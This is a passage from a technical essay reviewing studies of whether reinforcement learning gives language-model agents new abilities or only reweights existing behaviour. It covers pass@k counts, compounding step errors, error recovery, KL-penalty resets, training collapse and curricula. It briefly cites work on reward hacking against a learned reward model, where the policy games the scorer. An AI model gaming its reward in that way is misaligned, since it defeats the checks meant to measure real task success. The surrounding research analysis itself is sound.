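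*AuXSpec* (2026) provides a more convincing count. It used reinforcement learning to train a fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter model to write formal specifications for programs, and compared the model before and after this training on about 300 problems, with up to 256 samples per problem. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model didn't, while the starting model solved 1 that the trained model didn't. Chance is not a plausible explanation for this difference. The starting model solved 85.7% of the problems with 256 samples, less than the trained model solved with eight. However, the gap between them narrowed from 13.0 percentage points at 128 samples to 10.6 at 256, partly because the trained model had almost no problems left to solve. Zero successes in 256 samples rule out success rates above about 1.2%, so here too, training may only have made rare solutions more common.

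Results from smaller experiments are mixed. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025), 1.5-billion-parameter models that run code scored higher after reinforcement learning than after fine-tuning alone, particularly with few attempts, as would be expected if training reweights solutions the model can already produce. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that, in an inexpensive test, training Qwen3-14B raised success on a single attempt by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The researchers call the answer "decisive", but the pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, a difference of one problem.

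### Pretrained models as agents

*Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against the view that training expands the set of tasks agents can solve. It compares 14 purely pretrained models, of 3 to 35 billion parameters, to the versions their developers released after post-training, which covers instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The models had up to 128 attempts at each task in multi-turn tool calling (BFCL and ACEBench) and online shopping (WebShop).

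Pretrained models are bad at following the strict formats that agent benchmarks expect. Oh and colleagues therefore gave them a "harness", a simple prompt and more forgiving rules for reading their tool calls. Averaged over eight models, this raised the share of BFCL tasks solved within 32 attempts from 15% to 49%. With the harness, pretrained models usually solved far fewer tasks than the released versions on the first attempt, but overtook them with more attempts. On WebShop, the pretrained Gemma-4 model with 31 billion parameters solved over 85% of tasks within 128 attempts, compared with 56% for the released version, which it passed after about three attempts. The pretrained 4B model in the same family still solved fewer tasks than its released version after 128 attempts.

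Before post-training, the 31B model solved 87.6% of the WebShop tasks in some attempts but not in others, and never solved the remaining 12.4%. After post-training, it solved 26% of the tasks in every attempt and 44% in none. The post-trained model is more consistent, but it fails every attempt at many tasks that the pretrained model sometimes solved.

To summarize such losses, Oh and colleagues define a "sharpening tax", which compares how much each model gains from additional attempts. In its normalized form, the gain for one model is

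S(K) = average over k < K of (pass@K − pass@k) / (1 − pass@1)

and the tax is the pretrained model's S minus the released model's. At 128 attempts it was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. This doesn't mean that the pretrained model won 36 times. A model that climbs from 10% to 60% can gain more from extra attempts than one that climbs from 70% to 90%, and still be behind throughout.

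The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of agentic reinforcement learning. The developers haven't fully disclosed their training recipes, so the losses could come from any stage of post-training. Oh and colleagues also switched off the released models' thinking mode, and they ran the two versions of each model with different prompts and parsing rules because the harness made the released models perform worse. However, they report that reinforcement learning on a single type of agent task also causes these losses. Some of the loss is avoidable. In two agent environments, they sampled more randomly on hard tasks and less randomly on easy ones during training, which improved success on both single and many attempts compared with training at a fixed setting.

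These findings and the gains reported by Zhai and colleagues can both be right, because the two groups started from different models. Suppose a purely pretrained model solves a task in 5% of its attempts, instruction tuning cuts that to 0.1%, and agentic reinforcement learning then raises it to 20%. Given 64 attempts, the instruction-tuned model would have a 6% chance of solving the task at least once, and the trained agent would almost certainly solve it, so the task would probably count as newly solvable. But the pretrained model would have had a 96% chance with the same number of attempts. To tell a new ability from a recovered one, researchers would have to test all three models on the same tasks, with a harness that also works for the pretrained model.

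## Which parts of an agent's behavior the training changes

The effect in the earlier ten-step example grows with the length of the task. Suppose a task takes twenty steps, a single wrong step ruins it, and an untrained agent gets each step right 70% of the time. The agent completes the task in 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, of its attempts. It has a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 64 attempts. If training raises the rate per step to 95%, the agent completes the task 36% of the time.

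Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the calculation around. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can complete with probability s has about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For a 50% chance of success, this gives 2 steps at p = 70%, 14 at 95% and 69 at 99%. The last four percentage points add far more length than the 25 before them.

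### More reliable steps or a new solution

Some papers, including ProRL, claim that training finds new solution pathways, and cite problems that the base model never solved. One objection is that compounding can produce the same result without any new pathway. Suppose a base model takes the right step 10% of the time and training raises this to 95%. Over twenty steps, the success rate rises from 1 in 10²⁰ to 36%. At a billion attempts per second, the base model would take about 3,000 years to succeed once. But it already takes each correct step one time in ten, so it would be odd to say that the solution is absent from the base model.

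The reply is that the base model could not, in practice, produce the whole trajectory. Its users would never have seen the task completed, whereas the trained agent completes it in one in three attempts.

I think both sides are right, because the objection is about individual steps and the reply is about whole trajectories. If the base model can already take the steps, a researcher can find out what training might make possible by testing it one step at a time, but will see only failures if they just sample whole trajectories.

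### Errors that breed errors

The formula for H assumes that every step has the same, independent chance of success and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Real models violate both assumptions.

*h1* (2025) tested a model on chains of grade-school math problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 82.79% of single problems, 35.06% of chains of two, and 20.07% of chains of three. If its errors had been independent, it would have solved 68.54% of chains of two and 56.75% of chains of three. Training on single problems alone raised accuracy on them to 86.80%, but accuracy on chains of two rose only to 37.14%. *h1* concludes that long tasks require abilities that accuracy on single steps doesn't measure. The model already had these abilities to some degree before training, since it solved about a third of the two-problem chains.

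Sinha and colleagues found that models can fail at long tasks even when the tasks require no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. On every turn, they gave the model a word, and it had to look up the word's number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time.

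Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from pretraining, which teaches a model to continue a text in the way it began. Larger models also showed the effect, but models that reason before they answer largely did not.

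A mistake can therefore set an agent back more than one step, because it also makes the next mistake more likely. Training that stops mistakes from compounding could make an agent much more successful without improving how it acts when nothing has gone wrong.

### A few decisive tokens

Single-answer training hardly changes most of the model's choices. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, with two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. It measured how much their next-token probabilities differed at each position in the trained versions' answers to competition problems. One trained model's probabilities were almost identical to the base model's at more than 83% of positions, and the other's at more than 98%. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions. Where reinforcement learning changed the probabilities, it mostly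 shifted them among tokens that were already likely under the base model.

These few positions account for the gain in accuracy. When the base model wrote an answer but a small fraction of the tokens came from the trained model, accuracy rose toward the trained model's level. Putting a similarly small number of base-model tokens into the trained model's answers lowered accuracy to the base level. The base model still couldn't have made the improvement alone, because it needed the trained model to supply the right tokens.

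### Both agents in the same situation

Zhu and colleagues compared agents' whole actions. They collected intermediate situations from attempts by the untrained Qwen3-4B and a version trained with GRPO, half from each, and had both agents choose the next action 16 times in every situation. In FrozenLake, the grid game, they calculated the exact value of each move, assuming perfect play afterward. In DeepCoder-MT, where each action submits a program, they scored each action by the share of unit tests the program passed.

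The trained agent's actions were better on average than the untrained agent's in only 46.8% of the programming situations and 42.8% of the FrozenLake situations. Ties may lower these figures somewhat, but the average quality of its actions was also no higher. Its actions tended to be worse early in an attempt and better later.

The result was different after a mistake. In FrozenLake, the researchers created one by making a random move that took the agent farther from the goal. In the programming task, they had a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, alter the agent's program until it passed fewer tests. After these mistakes, the trained agent chose the better action in 65.7% of cases in FrozenLake and 67.3% in programming, and it also completed more of the tasks. In a separate test on BFCL, the tool-calling benchmark, the researchers gave both agents 191 failed tool calls from real attempts and one action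 to correct each.

| After an error | Untrained (%) | Trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake: task completed | 38.6 | 51.3 |
| DeepCoder-MT: task completed | 22.9 | 38.5 |
| BFCL: tool call corrected | 27.2 | 41.4 |

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial errors are only a stand-in for real ones. An agent may rarely make the kind of mistake that a smaller model introduces into its code. The BFCL result is useful here because the agents made those errors themselves. In one case, the trained agent removed an argument that the tool didn't support, instead of repeating the failed call.

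The quality measures may also slightly underrate the trained agent. A rough first program that reveals which tests fail can be sensible when nine more submissions remain, but it gets a low score. In FrozenLake, the calculation reduces the value of reaching the goal by 5% for every move. A step in the wrong direction adds two moves and so lowers the value by about 10%, even though training rewarded short and long routes equally.

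Single actions didn't improve, probably because GRPO gives a careless first submission full credit if the agent repairs it later. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331, while the average score for the next action fell by 0.097 on a fixed set of 512 situations.

Other training methods avoided the decline. BudgetMix, which varies the turn limit, made the agent's single actions better than the untrained agent's. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same state, also improved them in FrozenLake, but not consistently in programming, where two attempts rarely reach the same state. The pattern of ordinary actions staying the same while recovery improves therefore comes from this reward and this way of assigning credit, not from agentic reinforcement learning in general.

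### How recovery raises success

A variation on the twenty-step example shows how an agent can get worse at single steps and still complete many more tasks. Say that after each wrong step the agent has one chance to repair the damage, which takes an extra turn. If it gets a step right with probability p and repairs an error with probability r, it gets past each step with probability

p + (1 − p) × r

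In a hypothetical 20-step task, an untrained agent gets each step right on the first try 70% of the time and recovers from 20% of its mistakes. It therefore gets past each step 76% of the time and completes the task in 0.4% of attempts. The trained agent makes more mistakes, getting each step right on the first try only 65% of the time, but it recovers from 80% of them. It gets past each step 93% of the time and completes the task in 23% of attempts.

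If both agents are limited to exactly twenty turns, neither has time for repairs, so only flawless attempts succeed. The untrained agent then completes the task in 0.08% of attempts and the trained one in 0.02%. These numbers are invented, but when Zhu and colleagues cut the turn limit, the trained agents' lead did shrink or turn into a deficit.

### The probability of an action and of a whole attempt

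Zhu and colleagues also measured how probable the trained agent's actions are under the untrained model. On Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks, the average negative logarithm of this probability was 12.20 per action, compared with 10.25 for the untrained agent's own actions. They describe these as per-token values, but their formula adds up all the tokens in an action, and the values are far too high for single tokens. The untrained model therefore gives a typical action by the trained agent a probability of about 1 in 200,000, and a typical action of its own about 1 in 28,000. Both probabilities are small because there are many ways to write a command. The two sets of values overlap a great deal.

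For whole attempts, they added up a log-ratio over the turns:

log-ratio = Σ [log π(response | history) − log p₀(response | history)]

Here π is the trained model, p₀ is the untrained one, and a response includes the agent's reasoning as well as its action. The total reached about 228 for the trained agent's successful attempts and 26 for the untrained agent's. A log-ratio of 228 means the trained model is about 10⁹⁹ times as likely as the untrained one to write that exact attempt. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training makes the agent better at combining plausible actions into long sequences, which would explain how it solves tasks the untrained agent never solved.

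This explanation fits the arithmetic of long chains, but the number 10⁹⁹ adds little support to it. A log-ratio grows with the length of the text, even if the two models differ only slightly at each token. Zhai and colleagues report that their search agent drifted from its starting model by roughly 0.03 to 0.08 per token during training. At that rate, an attempt with 3,000 to 8,000 tokens of the agent's own text would reach a log-ratio of 228, which is the natural log of 10⁹⁹.

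To check whether the length of the attempts explains the gap between the two agents, Zhu and colleagues paired attempts at the same task whose lengths differed by at most 10%. The gap was still 186 on Terminal-Bench and 806 on BFCL, so length explains little of it.

The log-ratio still counts differences in wording. If the trained agent habitually starts its reasoning with "Let me check" where the untrained one writes "I will look at", every turn adds to the log-ratio, though both agents may then run the same command. The contrast between ordinary single actions and extraordinary whole attempts is also less clear than it looks, because the figures for single actions leave out the reasoning, while those for whole attempts include it.

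The reweighting formula also helps estimate how much of the log-ratio has nothing to do with success. In an environment without randomness, ideal reweighting multiplies the probability of every successful attempt at a task by the same factor, which is at most 1 divided by the untrained agent's success rate. If the untrained agent succeeds in 1% of its attempts, the log-ratio of a successful attempt can be at most 4.6. Even a log-ratio of 26 would require a success rate below 1 in 100 billion, and the untrained agent succeeded much more often than that on the tasks behind this figure. Training therefore changed the model far more than ideal reweighting would have, which is evidence that the formula doesn't describe agent training exactly. But the excess doesn't show that any of the actions were new, since changes in phrasing could account for most of it.

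### Searching and reading

Zhai and colleagues used three methods to look for the source of their search agent's gain. They applied all three to "bridge" questions, in which the second search depends on what the first one finds.

Researchers measured the untrained model's perplexity on 200 successful attempts by the trained agent. It was 2.07 for the search queries and 3.08 for the reasoning. They concluded that training changed how the agent uses what it finds more than what it searches for.

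However, reasoning may be harder to predict than queries, which often repeat words from the question. The figures for the fine-tuned model, which learned from scripted demonstrations, suggest this. Its queries had a perplexity of 2.73 and its reasoning 3.93, which is 44% higher. The gap was nearly the same for the GRPO agent, at 49%, despite its very different training. The perplexities themselves are more informative than the gap. In both queries and reasoning, the GRPO agent stayed closer to the untrained model than the fine-tuned agent did.

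In 64 attempts at a question, the untrained agent produced an average of 40.1 different sequences of search queries, compared with 45.5 for the GRPO agent and 14.7 for the fine-tuned agent. Reinforcement learning preserved the variety of the agent's searches, while imitation removed most of it. More variety could also help explain why the GRPO agent was slightly behind with one attempt and ahead with 64.

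Of the GRPO agent's sequences, 83.9% never occurred in the untrained agent's 64 attempts at the same question. However, a second batch from the untrained agent might contain just as high a percentage of new sequences. Suppose that one sequence accounts for 25 of its first 64 attempts and 39 others occur once each. Another 64 attempts would probably repeat the common sequence and contain about 39 new ones, so about 97.5% of the distinct sequences (39 of 40) would be new without any training. The count also treats two queries as different if they contain the same words in another order.

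Finally, they took the searches and search results from one agent's successful attempt, deleted its reasoning, and asked either that agent or the other one to answer the question from the results.

| Searches from | Answer from | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | Untrained agent | 10 of 77 |
| Untrained agent | Trained agent | 11 of 77 |
| Trained agent | Untrained agent | 12 of 81 |
| Trained agent | Trained agent | 12 of 81 |

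The trained agent answered one more question correctly than the untrained agent when both used the untrained agent's searches, and the two did equally well when both used the trained agent's searches. These differences are too small to show where the gain comes from. The scores are also strangely low, since every set of search results had already led to a correct answer once. Zhai and colleagues attribute the low scores to the simplified prompt. They also credit the increase from 77 to 81 questions to the trained agent's searches alone, but those are the numbers of questions the agents solved in the main experiment, where each did its own searching and reasoning.

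The researchers also read individual attempts. On all five bridge questions that only the trained agent solved, the untrained agent's first search returned the right name, but the agent then rephrased its first query, made the next one too specific, or picked out the wrong name. The trained agent's first search was almost the same, but it copied the name from the result directly into its next step. How the agent used that first result could therefore have made the difference, though five questions are very few and the researchers knew which agent had succeeded when they read the attempts. Searching and reading are also hard to separate here, because the untrained agent's misreading of one result led to a bad query.

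### Expansion through reweighting

Zhai and colleagues say that training expands what the agent can do and that it reweights strategies the base model already had. Whether these claims are compatible depends on what counts as expansion. Under their formal definition, the trained agent must solve a question that the untrained agent could not solve with any number of attempts, which reweighting can't achieve. They write that reweighting can enlarge the set of solvable questions only if the base model already contains the useful strategies "sparsely". But an agent that uses a successful strategy even once in a million attempts will eventually solve the question, so by their definition the question was solvable before training.

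The claims are compatible if expansion means solving more questions within a fixed number of attempts, which is what the experiment measured. In the earlier example with β = 0.2, reweighting raised the success rate on a question from 0.1% to 13%. An agent with 64 attempts usually fails every time at the first rate and almost certainly succeeds at least once at the second. This counts as expansion, although the agent is only using an existing strategy more often.

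These results are evidence of newly reached success, one of the three senses of "new". Tool-supplied success can't explain the differences, because both agents had the same tools. The results don't establish a new kind of step. The most distinctive change, more frequent recovery from errors, is clearly not one, because before training the agent already corrected 27% of the failed tool calls and completed 23% to 39% of the tasks after an artificial error.

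These tests could have missed a rare new step because they average over many actions. Researchers could check for one in the five bridge questions by stopping each attempt just after the first search and sampling the untrained agent's next query a few thousand times. If the untrained agent sometimes copies the right name, training made an existing step more reliable. If it never does, but the trained agent does so regularly, that would be evidence of a new kind of step.

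## How repeated rounds of training can move an agent beyond its starting behavior

Each update changes the policy, and the new policy produces the next batch of attempts, so in a long training run the agent soon learns from attempts the base model didn't produce. If an update makes an agent more likely to run the tests before it edits a program, the next batch contains more error messages, and later updates reinforce good responses to them. The untrained agent rarely ran the tests, so it rarely had to respond to those messages.

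In single-answer training, too, each update affects what the model practices next. A model that learns to start by writing an equation will then practice what comes after equations. But an agent's early actions also determine what it receives from its environment, so an update can lead to observations that the earlier agent would rarely have seen.

### Three rounds of debugging

Take an agent that fixes bugs and earns a reward only when the bug is gone. For easy bugs, it has to run the tests and read the error message. For medium bugs, it must then print the value of a variable just before the crash, and for hard ones it must also trace that value into another file. The untrained agent takes each step only 2% of the time, even when the situation calls for it. Each round of training raises one step to 90%. These are the percentages of attempts that succeed:

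| Bugs | Untrained | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Medium | 0.04 | 1.8 | 81 | 81 |
| Hard | 0.0008 | 0.036 | 1.6 | 73 |

Nearly all successes in the first round come from easy bugs, so training reinforces running the tests. The agent then usually runs them, which puts an error message in its context, and it solves medium bugs often enough for the second round to reinforce printing the value. In the same way, the third round reinforces tracing that value.

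Each round of training makes the agent 45 times as likely to take one step it could already take. Over three rounds, its success rate on hard bugs rises from 1 in 125,000 to 73%.

Ideal reweighting of whole trajectories could reach the same result in a single round, so the example is consistent with the formula. Repeated rounds make successes much easier to find. An agent that trained only on hard bugs would need an average of 125,000 attempts to get its first success. An agent that trained on all three kinds of bug would need an average of 50 attempts to get its first success in the first round, 56 in the second and 62 in the third.

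Repeated training could also produce a new kind of action, because the agent uses the same weights in different situations. For example, practice at printing values might raise the probability of a related action from one in a billion to one in a hundred, even though no earlier attempt had included it. This spillover isn't guaranteed, but if it happens and the new action appears in a successful attempt, further training can make that action common.

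### Waiting for the first success

An agent that succeeds with probability p needs 1/p attempts on average to succeed once. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) average this number over all prompts to measure how well a model covers the best responses. The hardest prompts dominate the average. If an agent succeeds 50% of the time on one prompt and 0.001% of the time on another, the average is about 50,000 attempts, almost entirely because of the second prompt.

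Practice on easier tasks can help an agent reach its first success on harder ones sooner. Wang and Ammanabrolu tested this with agents in TextWorld, a text adventure game. An untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 1% of quests with four rooms, six objects and eight steps. After training only on quests with two rooms, three objects and four steps, it completed 12% of the four-room quests. Training on quests with eight rooms, but still three objects and four steps, raised this to 21%. At that rate, eight attempts at a four-room quest would include at least one success 85% of the time, compared with 8% before training. Training directly on the four-room quests brought the success rate to 59%.

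### A penalty with a moving reference

The KL penalty can stop further rounds of training from improving the agent, even when it has successes to learn from. Under the formula, training with a fixed reference model can multiply the odds of success (the success rate divided by the failure rate) by at most e^(1/β). At β = 0.5, that is a factor of about 7.4, so a success rate of 0.1% can rise only to 0.73%.

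Developers can get past this limit by periodically making the current policy the new reference. With the same β, the second round raises the success rate to 5.2%, the third to 29% and the fourth to 75%. After n ideal rounds, the policy is

q_n(y) = p₀(y) × exp(nR(y) / β) / Z

This is the result of a single round with the penalty β/n. In the ideal case, then, resets only weaken the penalty.

Real training doesn't follow the ideal, and resets can work better than a weaker penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared the two on tasks where a learned model of human preferences gives the reward. The researchers lowered β on a schedule that gave both methods the same ideal policy in every round. This worked better than a fixed β, but resets worked better still. The researchers think this is because each reset keeps the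 policy close to responses that the reward model scored reliably in the previous round.

Huang and colleagues prove that a policy can lose its best responses during training. For example, suppose a model can give three answers to a prompt. The best earns a reward of 1 and has a probability of 12%, a good one earns 0.9 and has 70%, and a useless one earns 0 and has 18%. Basic policy-gradient training scales its adjustment to each answer by how often the model already gives that answer. The next small update therefore makes the good answer more likely and the best one less likely, though the average reward rises.

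In their theorem, the base model gives the best response at least one time in six, yet training makes that response exponentially unlikely, and recovery then takes exponentially many steps. A penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent this, because it has to be weak enough to let the policy improve. With resets, each round can have a strong penalty and make only a small change. Huang and colleagues prove that resets avoid this problem in a simplified model of single-answer training.

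The three-answer example depends on partial credit. When the reward is pass or fail and there is only one problem, the average reward is the success rate, so they can't move in opposite directions. With many problems, training can still raise the average reward while the agent loses rare solutions to some of them.

### When attempts become too similar

An agent trained with GRPO learns only when its attempts at the same task earn different rewards, but in long runs those attempts often become more alike. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RAGEN*, using four environments: a choice between two gambles, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, FrozenLake, and online shopping in WebShop. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on the first three and a 3-billion-parameter model on WebShop.

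Performance in the gambling task and Sokoban improved at first and then collapsed. Early on, the agents reasoned about the gambles in varied ways, but later they repeated the same phrases. Wang and colleagues call this an "Echo Trap" and suggest that training reinforces too strongly the shortcuts that earned rewards early. Training on WebShop succeeded, probably because the model already had a high success rate there at the start.

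In FrozenLake with PPO, the spread of rewards among attempts at the same task dropped sharply at step 40, which gave some warning before the average reward collapsed at step 90. Wang and colleagues then trained only on the tasks whose rewards varied most. With the top 75% of tasks, training stayed stable for 140 steps instead of 100, and with the top 50% it didn't collapse during the run. GRPO benefited less from this filtering.

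In *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It*, Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two small models with GRPO on 300 questions from BFCL, a tool-calling benchmark. Average success fell from 3.5% to 0% for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and from 12.5% to 1.5% for Qwen3-1.7B, but the models probably hadn't lost all of their ability. The 1.5B model had begun to mix up the special tokens that mark the start of a tool call and the end of a turn, and eventually it often output only those two tokens.

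Hao and colleagues also tested the collapsed 1.5B model on ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark. It scored 0% in the format used for training, compared with 31.6% for the untrained model. In a different format, it scored 24.75%, close to the untrained model's 26%. So it could still choose and call tools, but the training format triggered the faulty pattern. This evidence covers only simple tool calls, since both models scored 0% on the multi-turn tasks in the second format.

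In the most reliable remedy, Hao and colleagues alternated between supervised and reinforcement learning. Whenever every attempt at a question failed, they added a correct solution supplied by people to the supervised training set. The two models reached 20% and 23.25%. Because the models had help from human solutions, these gains don't show how far an agent can get on its own attempts.

Repeated training can also reduce how often an agent uses tools. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), an agent that answers questions about images used tools in about 20% of its attempts at the start of training and 2% to 3% at the end. An entropy bonus, which rewards less predictable output, gave the best accuracy, but tool use still ended low. In *Long-MDR* (2026), the researchers apply a stronger entropy bonus only after a collapse, when entropy keeps falling and rewards have stopped improving. They then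 return to an earlier checkpoint and resume training with the bonus and a lower learning rate.

### ProRL and long training

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) is the best-known attempt to continue training through repeated rounds, though it trains on single answers. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that ordinary runs stall after a few hundred steps because the accumulated KL penalty outweighs the reward. ProRL resets the reference model to a recent version of the policy and clears the optimizer's record of past updates.

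In *Scaling Up RL*, NVIDIA researchers Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) describe training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The training took about 16,000 GPU hours over eight consecutive runs, with resets when scores fell or stopped improving. In most runs they sampled 16 attempts per problem, at a high temperature to keep the attempts varied. Average scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming and 54.8 on logic puzzles.

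A reset clearly helped after the first run. When the researchers extended that run unchanged, its programming score dropped sharply, but after a reset with the same settings, scores kept rising. The reason is less clear. Their β was only 0.0001, which under the ideal formula puts almost no limit on improvement. Clearing the optimizer may have mattered as much as moving the reference. Later runs also changed the data, the rewards and the number of attempts, so we can't attribute the whole gain to the resets.

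The scores measure how reliably the model succeeds on a single attempt, and part of the puzzle gain came from learning the required answer format. The model often made no meaningful progress on some harder kinds of puzzle. Liu, Diao and colleagues attribute this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge. ProRL also claims to have found new solutions, but Wu and colleagues found that its model lost more solvable problems than it gained. Long training evidently improves a model a great deal, but it doesn't reliably enlarge the set of problems the model can solve.

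### Teaching just beyond the boundary

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports much more expansion on single-answer mathematics. In each of three rounds, the researchers first test the model with 256 attempts per training problem. They choose 10 problems that the model barely solves and 10 that it just fails to solve, and a stronger teacher model writes solutions to them. The model trains on these solutions, then practices with GRPO on problems matched to its current level.

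In five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, the method raised average pass@256 on three benchmarks by 9.8 points, while ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5. The number of unsolved problems across the models fell from 538 to 350. The trained models solved 226 of the original 538, so they must also have failed on 38 problems that the base models had solved.

Some of this gain may come from an artificially low starting point. The untrained Qwen3-8B solved only 23.3% of the AIME 2024 problems within 256 attempts, whereas in Lin and Xu's tests it solved 90% without tools. The two tests may have used different reasoning modes or length limits. If many of the base model's answers were cut off or in the wrong format, training could have recovered ability the model already had. The counts of unsolved problems also don't fully match the published percentages. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the percentages imply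 53 unsolved problems, but the count is 86.

Even if the whole gain is real, reinforcement learning didn't produce it alone, because the teacher's solutions can contain steps that the student would never have written. With this method, a little outside help can restart the training loop on tasks where every attempt fails, and experiments by Hao and colleagues suggest the same for agents.

### Composing known functions

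*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that reinforcement learning can build a new skill from ones a model already has. In its single-answer task, a model predicts what a function does to a string of text. If f reverses a string and g doubles each letter, then f("cat") is "tac" and g(f("cat")) is "ttaacc". A model may know both functions and still fail to apply one to the result of the other.

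The published data for *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* include 118,000 examples for a first stage of fine-tuning and, for reinforcement learning, 500,000 problems with one function and 500,000 with two. The functions are made up, which is useful because the model is unlikely to have seen their combinations in pretraining. Yuan and colleagues conclude that a model can learn genuinely new skills by composing ones it already has. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reuses the task and takes 24 basic functions from it.

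Other experiments found narrower limits. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models solved chains of algebra problems in which each part used the previous answer. If supervised training had included two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without them, reinforcement learning on the longer chains brought no improvement, although the model could do each part separately. The researchers acknowledge that this is in tension with the findings of Yuan and colleagues. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on separate mathematics skills often scored above 69% on each, but almost always failed when a problem combined two of them.

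The results may differ because the training problems did. Yuan and colleagues rewarded success on two-function problems, which a model might occasionally solve before it can compose functions reliably. *OMEGA* left combined problems out of training, so training never rewarded composition. *Select and Improve* started reinforcement learning with three-part problems, on which first successes are probably much rarer. Adding two-part problems to the reinforcement learning stage would test this explanation.

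Yuan and colleagues' result is good evidence that the trained model succeeds where it previously failed, but whether it takes a new kind of step depends on how we describe the steps. Applying g to a string is familiar to the model, whether the string came from the prompt or from f, though using f's result as the input to g may be new. Researchers could test this by sampling the untrained model many times with f's correct result already in its context.

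### Giving agents more turns as they learn

For agents, developers can also make practice harder by raising the limit on turns per attempt. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a search task. When the agent was allowed 10 turns from the start, its performance improved quickly and then collapsed. With a limit of 5, training was stable but the agent stopped improving. The paper's method, ScalingInter-RL, starts with a low limit and raises it in stages. It eventually outperformed both fixed limits. The low limit at first leaves less room for useless actions, which GRPO would reinforce whenever the attempt succeeded. Later, the higher limit lets the agent reach situations it couldn't reach before.

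The table compares a 7-billion-parameter model before training, after ordinary reinforcement learning and after training with gradually more turns, in percent of tasks solved.

| Environment | Untrained | Ordinary training | Gradually more turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena (websites) | 9.8 | 22.0 | 26.0 |
| Search questions | 18.75 | 34.0 | 38.25 |
| TextCraft (crafting game) | 42.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 |

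Most of the gain came from reinforcement learning itself. The extra gain from the schedule was 2 of 50 WebArena tasks, 17 of 400 search questions and 2 of 100 crafting tasks. Each of these differences is small enough to be chance.

The TextCraft results by difficulty resemble the debugging example. The untrained model solved 81% of the simplest crafting tasks, 41% at the next level and none of the 25 at the third. After ordinary training it solved 18 of those 25, and after training that gradually allowed more turns it solved 19. But the untrained model had only one attempt at each task, so its average success rate at the third level could have been as high as about 11%. With many attempts, it might have solved several of those tasks.

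### The comparison with AlphaZero

Game-playing systems are the best-known evidence that reinforcement learning can produce skill in an agent that starts with almost none. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) started with random weights, used no human games, and learned chess, shogi and Go well enough to beat the strongest existing programs.

In the strict sense, even AlphaZero only reweighted its starting behavior, because its untrained network gave every legal move some probability. If a player has about 30 legal moves on each of 40 turns, random play produces a particular sequence of 40 moves about once in 10⁵⁹ games. Restricting training to behavior that had some probability at the start therefore puts no useful limit on what it can achieve. In practice, training is limited by whether the learner gets useful feedback along the way.

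AlphaZero got useful feedback from the start because it played against itself. Even when it played badly, one side won every game that wasn't drawn, and its opponent improved as it did. An agent trained on a fixed set of difficult bugs may fail every time. Curricula try to prevent this by matching the difficulty of tasks to the agent's current ability.

Chess was also fast to simulate. AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself, while Zhai and colleagues' search agent made 16,000 attempts in 55 hours. Text games and grid worlds are fast and easy to restart. Software projects can run in a sandbox, but a full test suite may take minutes. For WebArena, Xi and colleagues had to add a way to restore each web server after an episode, and a live website can't be restored this way.

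Some agent environments have rewards as exact as a win in chess, such as whether a player in FrozenLake reached the goal. A software test suite is less exact because a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Exact rewards and simple rules probably help explain why Xi and colleagues' gains varied so much across environments. Their method raised the score in SciWorld, a simulated science environment, from 1.5 to 50.5, a much larger gain than on websites or search questions.

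Search is the largest difference between how AlphaZero and agents trained with GRPO learn. Before each move in training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, then trained its network to prefer the moves that the search favored. This gave the network a separate training target for every position, and the search could find better moves than the network would have chosen alone. GRPO instead runs whole attempts and gives every action in an attempt the same credit. Developers could add search where they can copy the environment and try several actions from the same point, as in a text game or a sandbox, but not where the agent is talking to a real customer.

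Language agents have a large advantage over AlphaZero because they start from a pretrained model. Random play in chess still consists of legal moves, but a language model with random weights would almost never write a valid command. Pretraining makes the first successes possible on many tasks, so the early rounds of training mostly build on habits from pretraining. Later rounds can move far from those habits only if the environment keeps providing tasks that the agent sometimes solves.

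## Whether reweighting limits the goals an agent can learn

If training only makes existing behavior more frequent, how close an agent's goals must stay to those of its base model depends on what counts as a goal and on how much training it takes for the model to favor one goal over others it could pursue.

### Two meanings of goal-directedness

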